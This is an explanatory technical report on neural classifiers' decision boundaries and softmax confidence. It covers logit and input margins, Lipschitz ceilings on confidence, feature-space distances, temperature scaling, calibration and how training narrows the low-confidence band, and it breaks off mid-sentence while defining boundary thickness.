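# Decision boundaries and confidence scores in neural classifiers

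## What are logits, confidence and a decision boundary?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. It can also report its confidence in the label as a number between 0 and 1. If every possible input is a point in a space, the classifier divides that space into regions, each with one label, and the surfaces where regions meet are its decision boundaries. Confidence tends to fall as an input nears a boundary, and an input has to cross one to get a different label. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers.

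### One image, from pixels to label

Image classifiers are often tested on CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes of 6,000, such as ships, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers. That list is one point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the input space.

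*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of networks, describes a typical way to compute an image's last-layer features. The network first subtracts the average value of each pixel. It then passes the result through a stack of layers, each of which slides 3×3 filters across the grids of numbers from the previous layer and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The grids shrink from 32×32 to 16×16 to 8×8, while the number of filters grows from 16 to 32 to 64. Finally, the network averages each of the 64 grids into a single number. Those 64 numbers are the image's last-layer features, and the 64-dimensional space that contains them is the feature space.

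Classes enter only at this point. For each class i the network stores a list of 64 weights, wᵢ, and an offset, bᵢ. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the offset. With h for the list of features, the result is

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

This number is the class's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a deep classifier as these two parts, a feature extractor and a linear head. In the 14-layer ResNet used as a test case in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025), the head has only 640 of the network's 174,128 weights, and the rest are used to compute the features.

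The last step turns logits into something that looks like a set of probabilities. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every output is positive and together they add up to one. Take three classes, cat, dog and horse, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "cat", the class with the largest output, and the confidence is that largest output, 0.67. (Some papers use the word more loosely. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, also apply it to the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly they are spread.)

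Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the largest logit and the largest output give the same label. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same three outputs as 2, 1 and 0. The ratio of any two outputs is e raised to the difference of their logits. In this example, the logit for "cat" is 1 higher than the logit for "dog", so the output for "cat" is 2.72 times the output for "dog". The formula does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time, which is a separate property called calibration.

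### The boundary and two distances to it

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022), an input lies on the decision boundary when two or more classes tie for the highest output. An input with logits of 2, 2 and 0 is on the boundary, but one with logits of 2, 1 and 1 is not, because the tie is for second place. Taking the largest output does not give a unique label on the boundary, so in that paper the label is drawn at random from the tied classes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as every input where those two logits are equal. Read literally, this includes inputs where some other class has a higher logit than both. Here, "decision boundary" refers only to ties for first place, because only those affect the label.

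Two margins measure how far an input is from a tie. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the example and zero on a decision boundary. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, because the logit margin is a gap between outputs and the input margin is a distance between inputs.

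The two margins also differ greatly in how much computation they require. A single run of the network gives the logit margin. Computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks, as Ngnawé and colleagues note, so researchers search for the closest input they can find with a different label and measure how far away it is. That distance is an upper bound on the true margin. Much of the practical interest in confidence comes from the hope that the logit margin, which is easy to compute, can stand in for the input margin.

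The input margin also depends on the norm used to measure distance, so a reported margin means little unless the norm is stated. Two norms are common. The Euclidean or l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each of the 3,072 numbers. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. The choice of norm can reverse which of two image changes counts as larger. If colour values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value in the image by 8/255, a barely visible amount, gives an l-infinity distance of 0.03 and an l2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 under both norms. The faint overall shift is therefore the larger change under l2 but much the smaller one under l-infinity.

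### Flat in feature space, bent in input space

The linear head makes the boundaries in feature space easy to describe. Two classes tie where wᵢ·h + bᵢ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ, which rearranges to

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h = bⱼ − bᵢ

This is the equation of a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line in a plane. With ten classes, at most nine such hyperplanes bound each class's region. The Euclidean distance from a point in feature space to the hyperplane between classes i and j is exactly the difference between the two logits divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ. If the logits are 2 and 1 and that length is 2, the distance is 0.5.

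If all pairs of weight lists were equally far apart, the logit margin would be exactly proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. Trained networks come fairly close to this. Pearce and colleagues inspected the last layers of several networks and found that the weight lists had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spread directions. The pattern was weaker with many classes, where related classes, such as dog breeds, shared features and had weights that pointed in more similar directions.

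A boundary that is flat in feature space can bend in pixel space. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the input has just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the features are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and two classes tie where the features sum to 1. In feature space, this boundary is a straight line. In input space, it is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1 where both numbers are positive. Where x₁ is negative, its feature is zero, so the boundary is the line x₂ = 1. Likewise, where x₂ is negative, the boundary is x₁ = 1. The boundary in input space therefore has two corners, where these three straight pieces meet.

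Real ReLU networks do the same thing on a larger scale. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) describes them as continuous and piecewise linear. The input space is divided into many pieces, and within each piece the logits are linear functions of the pixels, plus a constant. The boundary is ordinarily flat inside a piece. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), it changes direction only where it meets a surface on which some unit in an earlier layer switches on or off. Replacing ReLU with a smoother operation gives a curved boundary. Paiton and colleagues replaced it with an operation called ELU because the usual formulas for curvature need a twice-differentiable function. The change had little effect on accuracy.

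### Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice and still move the input across a decision boundary. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates such examples while the network is learning and trains the network on them with their correct labels.

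Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest label-changing perturbations of CIFAR-10 images and worked out how accuracy falls as the permitted length grows. At an l2 length of 0.5, accuracy fell from 95.25% to zero for a conventionally trained network and from 90.83% to 65.4% for its adversarially trained counterpart. Spread evenly over an image, a change of that length would move each colour value by a little over 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The adversarially trained network was also about four percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes such a loss as typical of adversarial training, which it counts among the few defences that have held up.

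How an attacker finds such a change depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel moves each logit and so which direction leads most steeply towards a tie. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. Each input with its answer is one query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the model returns its softmax outputs. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the predicted label. Other authors call decision-based attacks hard-label, and this report uses the term label-only.

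An attacker learns more from confidence scores than from a label alone. Because softmax produces the scores, an attacker who receives 0.67 and 0.24 can take the logarithm of their ratio and recover the logit margin of 1, apart from rounding error. The attacker can then see whether a small change to the image raises or lowers the margin, even when the label stays the same. An attacker who receives only "cat" learns which side of the boundary the input is on. Most small changes leave that label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the boundary is now nearer. Chen and colleagues nonetheless regard label-only access as the most practical setting for an attack.

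### Why the boundary matters for understanding a model

Paiton and colleagues begin by claiming that decision boundaries in input space fully describe a classifier. This is true of its labels, because anyone with a complete map of the boundaries and the class in each region could reproduce every label the network would give without knowing its weights. This makes decision boundaries attractive to study in interpretability, the effort to understand what a trained network has learned.

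Some evidence suggests that the shape of a network's decision boundary is related to how well the network performs. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimated how much boundary surface lies in local patches of the space. On several image tasks, convolutional networks with less boundary surface were more accurate. The relationship was less stable from task to task in fully connected networks, so the size of the surface is not a general measure of a network's quality.

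Drawing a decision boundary is much harder than defining it. Projecting thousands of dimensions onto two distorts distances and can place different inputs at the same point. *SplineCam* (2023) avoids this distortion for piecewise-linear networks by computing the boundary exactly, but only on two-dimensional slices of the input space, which leave out nearly every direction in which an image can change.

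Users see at most a label and a confidence, and they act on the confidence. For example, NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the cases it marks as uncertain to human analysts. The decision boundaries alone do not determine the confidence. Doubling every logit keeps tied logits tied, so no boundary moves and no label changes. But the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.67 to 0.87.

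## Why does confidence fall at the boundary?

Confidence cannot exceed 1/2 on a decision boundary, because two classes tie for the highest softmax output there. If each has output p, then 2p cannot exceed 1, since softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1. With only two classes, the confidence on the boundary is exactly 1/2. With more classes it is lower, because the other classes also have positive outputs. Where three classes tie, it is at most 1/3. If all K classes tied, it would be 1/K, the lowest confidence possible with K classes. Doubling every logit raises the confidence in most places, but no rescaling can raise it above 1/2 on a boundary.

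Confidence also can't jump to that value. The usual operations inside a network are continuous, so a small enough change to the input makes an arbitrarily small change to the logits. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax's outputs change by at most half as much as the logits, under any of the usual norms. If no logit moves by more than 0.1, no output moves by more than 0.05. Many earlier papers had assumed a limit twice as large. Under the Euclidean norm, the change in the outputs comes closest to half the change in the logits near a two-way tie, where two outputs are near 1/2 and the rest are near zero.

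Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, that the label switches abruptly at a boundary even though the scores behind it vary continuously. If an input starts with a confidence of 0.99, that confidence therefore has to pass through every value down to one half before the label can switch, even if the change to the input is extremely small.

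*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) plots a network's softmax outputs along straight lines between pairs of images. Most lines crossed a boundary once, far from both images. Some crossed several times, which was more common between test images than between training images. The top two classes tie at each crossing, so confidence there falls to one half or below.

### How the logit margin limits confidence

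The same reasoning gives limits away from the boundary. Let c be the confidence, z₁ the highest logit and m the logit margin. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives

c = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z₁ − zⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 losing classes. The runner-up contributes exactly e^(−m). Every other losing class is at least as far behind, so it contributes something between zero and e^(−m). The whole sum therefore lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)e^(−m), and

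1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ c ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

With two classes, the upper and lower limits on confidence for a given logit margin are equal, so the margin alone determines the confidence. With more classes, the confidence also depends on how far the remaining logits are below the largest. For three classes and a margin of 1, it can range from 0.58 to 0.73. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, while logits of 2, 1 and 1, which have the same margin, give the minimum of 0.58.

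| Logit margin | Upper limit on confidence | Lower limit, 10 classes | Lower limit, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) includes a short proof of nearly the same lower limit for networks that use softmax to choose which of their parts process an input. If the logits go into softmax unscaled, the combined share of the losing options is at most (K − 1)e^(−m). Each extra unit of the margin m cuts that maximum by a factor of about 2.7, so confidence soon gets close to 1.

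*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats this saturation as a loss of information about how difficult an input is. It also assumes that the distance to the boundary is proportional to the highest logit, which can't be true in general, because adding 100 to every logit raises the highest one without moving any boundary.

With three or more classes, an input closer to a tie doesn't always have lower confidence. Logits of 2, 2 and 0 are on a boundary and give a confidence of 0.47. Logits of 2, 1.8 and 1.8 are off the boundary, with a margin of 0.2, but give a confidence of only 0.38 because both of the other logits are close to the largest.

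### Two classes and a straight boundary

The link between confidence and distance is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes its logits directly from the input with no hidden layers. Write w for the difference between the two classes' weight lists and ‖w‖ for its length. For each unit of distance travelled straight away from the boundary, the logit margin grows by ‖w‖. At distance d it is m = ‖w‖d, so

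c = 1 / (1 + e^(−‖w‖d))

If ‖w‖ is 2, the confidence is 0.50 on the boundary, 0.73 at a distance of 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Confidence rises fastest at the boundary, by ‖w‖/4 (here 0.5) per unit of distance, and more slowly farther away. Along a line that crosses the boundary, one class's output follows an S-shaped curve and the other's follows its mirror image. Confidence is the higher of the two outputs, so its graph is V-shaped, with a minimum of 0.5 at the boundary.

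This curve has a statistical explanation as well as a mechanical one. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) analysed two equally common classes whose examples scatter around two centres in round Gaussian clouds of equal spread. Halfway between the centres, an input is equally likely to have come from either class, so the correct probability for each is 1/2. They proved that the correct probability for a class at any point is 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), where r is the distance from the midway plane, positive on that class's side and negative on the other, and α is the distance between the centres divided by the variance of each cloud. With centres 2 apart and a variance of 1, α is 2, which gives the same numbers as the linear example.

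They also trained a very small network on 20,000 examples from two such clouds. Its output changed fastest near the boundary, at a peak rate of 0.507 per unit of distance, compared with 0.5 in theory. Its boundary was on average only about 0.02 units from the correct one.

Low confidence near that boundary is justified because the classes overlap there. Standard image datasets have little uncertainty from overlapping classes, according to Pearce and colleagues. When an attacker slightly alters a clear photograph of a cat to push it across a boundary, people still see a cat. Confidence falls as the image approaches the boundary because the gap between two logits shrinks, whether or not the image has become ambiguous.

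### A ceiling for deep networks

In a deep network the boundary bends and the logit margin doesn't grow at a constant rate. Suppose, though, that it never changes by more than L per unit of distance in input space. At the nearest boundary point, a distance d away, the logit margin is zero. At the input itself it can then be at most Ld, and the upper limit from before becomes

c ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−Ld))

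A function that never changes faster than some fixed rate is called Lipschitz, and the smallest such rate is its Lipschitz constant. Published constants usually describe the whole list of logits, so converting one to L, the constant for the gap between two logits, takes an extra factor. If the list moves by a Euclidean length of s, the gap changes by at most √2 times s, which happens when one logit rises by s/√2 and the other falls by s/√2. A network whose logits have a constant of 1 can have an L as large as √2. Brau and colleagues give the corresponding factor for other norms, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also sets out the result for a general norm.

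Researchers more often use the inequality in the other direction. If the logit margin is m, a change to the input must have length at least m/L to alter the label. This guaranteed safe distance is called a certificate, and it can be computed from a single run of the network. A wrong label can also have a large certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable.

The ceiling doesn't limit how low the confidence can be. If a network's logits hardly vary over some region, its confidence can be about one half even far from any boundary. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, the ceiling also doesn't guarantee that inputs farther from the boundary have larger logit margins. For example, suppose L = 10, and one input is at a distance of 0.1 with a margin of 0.9, while another is at a distance of 0.5 with a margin of 0.2. Both satisfy the inequality, but the input nearer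 the boundary has the larger margin.

When L is large, the ceiling is too high to restrict much. Brau and colleagues mapped the logit margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer ResNet, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. With ten classes, a margin of 10.2 means a confidence of at least 0.9996. The second network's logits had a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its boundary was guaranteed to be at least 0.24 away, more than three times as far. That guarantee corresponds to a much smaller logit margin, about 0.34, for which an unscaled softmax gives a confidence of at most about 0.58.

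Finding L is difficult too. The usual shortcut is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. The product is a valid upper limit but often a very loose one, because it assumes that a single change gets the maximum stretch at every layer. For one feed-forward network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports 998 from the product, 407 from a more careful calculation, and 28 as the largest value measured. If each is used as the Lipschitz constant of the logits, with the √2 factor applied, the ceilings on confidence at a distance of 0.01 are 0.9999993, 0.997 and 0.60 respectively. Only the last is informative, but it comes from sampling, so an unsampled input could exceed it.

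The gap between the upper and lower estimates of a network's Lipschitz constant widens with depth. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) studied a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the true value is probably much closer to the lower one. They also studied a two-dimensional toy problem, which was small enough to check a million points across the whole space. The steepest change they found was 144 per unit, near the decision boundary, compared with 136 at the training points and 389 from the layer product.

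For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the layer product gives no finite limit. Their attention layers multiply the input by functions of itself, so their rate of change can grow without limit as the input grows. Pixel values are bounded, so some finite L still applies to real images, though it could be very large. The tie argument still holds because it requires only continuity.

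For some networks, the inequality is nearly an equality. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed so that, with two classes, the score changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary. The score then equals the distance to the boundary, so the confidence follows the linear formula even though the boundary is curved.

### Low confidence far from a tie

A confidence above one half rules out a tie at that exact input, but the ResNet example shows that a tie can still be nearby. Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean a tie is near. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.3 and splits the other 0.7 evenly among the rest. Each other class gets about 0.0007, so the top class's probability is about 428 times as large as any other. The logit margin is the natural logarithm of 428, about 6.1. In a two-class problem, the same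 margin would give a confidence of 0.998.

An even spread is the extreme case, and it sets a limit on the margin. Rearranging the lower limit on confidence gives

m ≤ ln((K − 1)c / (1 − c))

At a confidence of 0.3, the logit margin can be at most 1.35 with ten classes and 6.1 with 1,000. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a million classes would raise it to just 13. The margin reaches the limit only when the other classes share the remaining probability equally, which is unlikely in practice. Related classes share features, so a photograph that raises the logit of one dog breed tends to raise those of others, and a low top score may well come with a close runner-up.

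A small logit margin doesn't necessarily mean that an image is close to the boundary in pixel space. The distance also depends on how quickly the logits change as the image changes, and we can't determine that rate from the scores for one image.

### Exact distances in feature space

The flat boundaries of feature space allow exact distances. If i is the predicted class, the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of the distances to the hyperplanes between i and each rival j:

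distance = minⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The nearest hyperplane is always a real decision boundary, where the predicted class ties with another for the highest score. If a third class overtook the predicted one on the way there, its hyperplane would have been nearer. For norms other than the Euclidean, Ngnawé and colleagues give the same formula but measure the length of wᵢ − wⱼ differently. Under l-infinity, for example, that length is the sum of the absolute weight differences.

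The class with the nearest boundary is not always the runner-up. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and 3.5, and the winner's weight vector differs from the runner-up's by a vector of length 2 and from the third class's by a vector of length 4. The boundary with the runner-up is then 1/2 = 0.5 away, but the boundary with the third class is only 1.5/4 = 0.375 away.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023), an unfinished draft, derives confidence limits from feature-space distance. Its first theorem on these limits is wrong as stated. The theorem uses the distance δ to the nearest boundary and the weight difference for the class on the other side, and its proof assumes that no other rival has a higher logit than that class. In the example above, the theorem would guarantee a confidence of at least 0.69, but the actual confidence is 0.63. A later remark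 in the paper acknowledges that the class across the nearest boundary may not be the runner-up.

The paper's next result avoids the error by using the smallest weight difference between any two classes, ρ. Every rival's hyperplane is at least δ away, so its logit is at least ρδ below the winner's, and the confidence is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−ρδ)). The largest weight difference, ρ′, gives an equally sound upper limit. The class across the nearest boundary has a logit at most ρ′δ below the winner's, so the confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^(−ρ′δ)).

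Yousefzadeh calculated the two limits on confidence for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with 768 features. The weight differences were almost equal, with ρ = 0.876 and ρ′ = 0.969. Any input at least 3 units from the boundary has at least 60% confidence, and any input within 0.42 units has at most 60%. Confidence is guaranteed to be at least 90% from a distance of about 5.02 units (the paper prints 5.07, which seems to be an arithmetic slip). The average distance was 5 units, where the limits put confidence between 90% and 99%.

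The limits also show that a confidence score only loosely determines the distance to the boundary, even in feature space. An input with 60% confidence could be anywhere from 0.42 to 2.97 units from the boundary, a sevenfold range. The unequal weights account for very little of this. With the same weight differences but only two classes, the range would be 0.42 to 0.46. The rest comes from the other eight classes, which together can receive anywhere from almost none to most of the remaining 40%.

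Pearce and colleagues worked out the shape of the region where confidence is low. With two classes, it is a strip between two flat surfaces parallel to the boundary. With more classes, the region's edges curve where boundaries meet, because several competing classes are close there and confidence stays low further from any single boundary. Yousefzadeh concludes that only closeness to a boundary can explain low confidence. This is right in feature space, provided that what counts as "close" depends on the number of classes.

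None of these distances converts directly into an amount of change in the pixels. A move of 5 units in feature space might require a large change to the image or one too faint to see. Some points in feature space also don't correspond to any image. For example, if the last features come from a ReLU, they can't be negative, so no input can reach the nearest boundary point if it has negative features.

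## How wide is the band of low confidence?

The position of a decision boundary does not determine the width of the low-confidence band around it. Doubling every logit doesn't move the boundaries, but in a linear two-class classifier it halves the distance from the boundary at which confidence reaches any given level. Two classifiers can therefore agree on the label of every input and still have bands of very different widths.

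With two classes, a confidence of c requires a logit margin of ln(c/(1 − c)), which for 90% is ln 9, or about 2.20. If the slope is k, an input reaches that margin at a distance of 2.20/k from the boundary. The band between 90% confidence on one side and 90% on the other is therefore 4.39/k wide.

| Confidence at the band's edges | Width for slope k | k = 2 | k = 146 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.20/k | 1.10 | 0.015 |
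| 90% | 4.39/k | 2.20 | 0.030 |
| 99% | 9.19/k | 4.60 | 0.063 |
| 99.9% | 13.81/k | 6.91 | 0.095 |

The slope of 146 is the average derived from Brau and colleagues' measurements of an ordinary ResNet near one CIFAR-10 image. At that slope, shifting each colour value by about a seventh of one step on the 0 to 255 scale can move an image across the whole 90% band. The true band is probably somewhat wider, and could be up to twice as wide, because with CIFAR-10's ten classes confidence reaches 90% at a margin between 2.20 and 4.39.

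### Changing the width with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax. This changes the slope to k/T and makes the 90% band T times as wide, at 4.39T/k, but doesn't move any boundary. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The label is still "cat", but the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

The factor of exactly T depends on having two classes and a constant slope, but a weaker result holds for any classifier. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that raising the temperature makes the outputs for a given input more even, or leaves them unchanged if all the logits are equal. The largest output never rises, so the band never shrinks. They also point out that temperature can be applied without the logits, by raising each softmax output to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to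 one.

More flexible adjustments can move boundaries. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds an offset for each class, which may give the second-ranked class the highest score. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only adjustment of this linear kind that preserves the top class for every list of logits.

### What calibration does to the band

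People usually change the temperature to improve calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. The standard summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. For example, if half the predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% accuracy, and the other half in a bin with an average confidence of 0.70 and 66% accuracy, the error is 0.045.

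To choose T, an engineer runs the trained network on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples it did not train on, and picks the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the output for the correct class, averaged over the examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that a single best T exists as long as the network gets at least one of these examples wrong. If it gets them all right, lowering T always reduces the loss, so the procedure shrinks the band towards zero width. This can happen just because the calibration set is too small, so they suggest not letting T fall below 1.

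Calibrating a classifier once nearly always meant widening its band of low confidence. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 had an average confidence well above its accuracy. A much older 5-layer design was less accurate but well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the image models of the time were well calibrated, and that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated.

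More recent networks are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut these errors to 0.016 and 0.021. Correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1, so calibration narrows the band of low confidence for these newer networks.

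A temperature fitted to one kind of image may not suit another. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with effects such as fog and blur, temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 0.034 at the highest severity. The method can work very well in a narrow domain. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that temperature scaling removed 85 to 95% of the calibration error in every network tested in the same team's earlier study of cervical cell images.

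Fitting a temperature usually changes the width only modestly. *STAMP* (2026) fitted temperatures to a range of ImageNet models, and the highest for any model with a working classifier head was 1.37, which would widen a two-class band of constant slope by 37%. Slopes differ far more than this between networks. Brau and colleagues built their second network to be stable, and its slope was at most about 1.4, roughly a hundredth of the ordinary ResNet's.

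Calibration also isn't designed to produce a particular width, because the best T depends on how often the network is right about ordinary images, not on how far they are from a boundary. A network that is right 99.9% of the time should report confidences averaging 99.9%, even if a tiny change to each image would change the predicted label.

### Why training narrows the band

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss on their training examples. With two classes, the loss on a correctly labelled example with logit margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and it never reaches zero. If the data are separable, some setting of the weights gives every training example the right label. Doubling all the logits from that setting lowers the loss on every example without moving the boundary, so larger weights can always reduce the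 loss further.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier with no offset. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. Here ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It defines the maximum-margin boundary, which is the separating boundary whose nearest training examples are as far away as possible. The boundary ends up there because an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins eventually do nearly all the pulling.

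The formula also gives the width of the band late in training. If γ is the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to the nearest training example, ŵ has length 1/γ. If we ignore the remainder, the slope is ln t/γ, and confidence reaches 90% at a distance of 2.20γ/ln t from the boundary. The band keeps narrowing, but very slowly. This distance is 32% of the way to the nearest example after 1,000 steps and 16% after a million.

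Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the length of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on validation images, which the network had not trained on, fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the network made its remaining mistakes with more confidence as its logits grew. Guo and colleagues also saw test error fall on CIFAR-100, from 29% to 27%, while the test loss rose.

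Doubling the last layer's weights would halve the width of the band if nothing else changed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the earlier layers were still changing too, so those lengths don't give the width of its band. The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. It also depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues show an example in which Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, reaches a different boundary. *Position* (2026) describes a later extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number.

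When the classes overlap, some training examples lie on the wrong side of any reasonable boundary. Larger logits increase the loss on those examples, which limits how far the logits grow. This is why the small network that Panahi and colleagues trained on two overlapping clouds ended up with nearly the correct slope. Large image classifiers can often fit every training image, so this limit does not apply to them.

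### Weight decay and softer labels

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the weights, so beyond some point, larger logits raise the penalty by more than they reduce the rest of the loss. Take a linear classifier with two training examples, one on each side of the boundary at a distance of 1. With a slope of k, the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−k)), which falls as k increases. With an added penalty of 0.005k², the total is lowest at a slope of about 3.36, and the band where confidence is below 90% is 1.31 wide. Cutting the penalty to a tenth of that raises the best slope to about 5.25 and narrows the band to 0.84. The boundary is halfway between the two examples in both cases.

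Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving as they increased it, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) likewise found that networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated.

Changing the labels can also stop the growth. Label smoothing trains the network towards an output slightly below 1 for the correct class. With two classes and a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 19, about 2.94, and a larger margin increases it. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a truck has a target of 0.5 for each, so the network learns to change its confidence gradually along the line between the two images.

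Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, found that regularization shortens the feature vectors that reach the last layer. Since the offsets in that layer are close to zero, halving a feature vector roughly halves all the logits, just as a temperature of 2 would. To check that this rarely changes the label, they moved correctly classified feature vectors towards the origin in 100 equal steps. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the label first became wrong at step 99.9 on average. The earliest average among the models tested was step 90, for a small transformer on ImageNet.

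### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a way to measure the band in networks with curved boundaries. They consider the straight line between two inputs that the network labels differently, as i and j. At each point on the line, g is the output for class i minus the output for class j. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where g lies between two chosen levels, α and β, averaged over many such pairs of inputs.

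In a linear classifier with two classes, the outputs are p and 1 − p, so g = 2p − 1. If u is the logit of class i minus that of class j, rearranging the softmax formula gives u = ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)). Along a line at right angles to the boundary, u changes by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. If the line is long enough to reach both levels, the thickness is therefore

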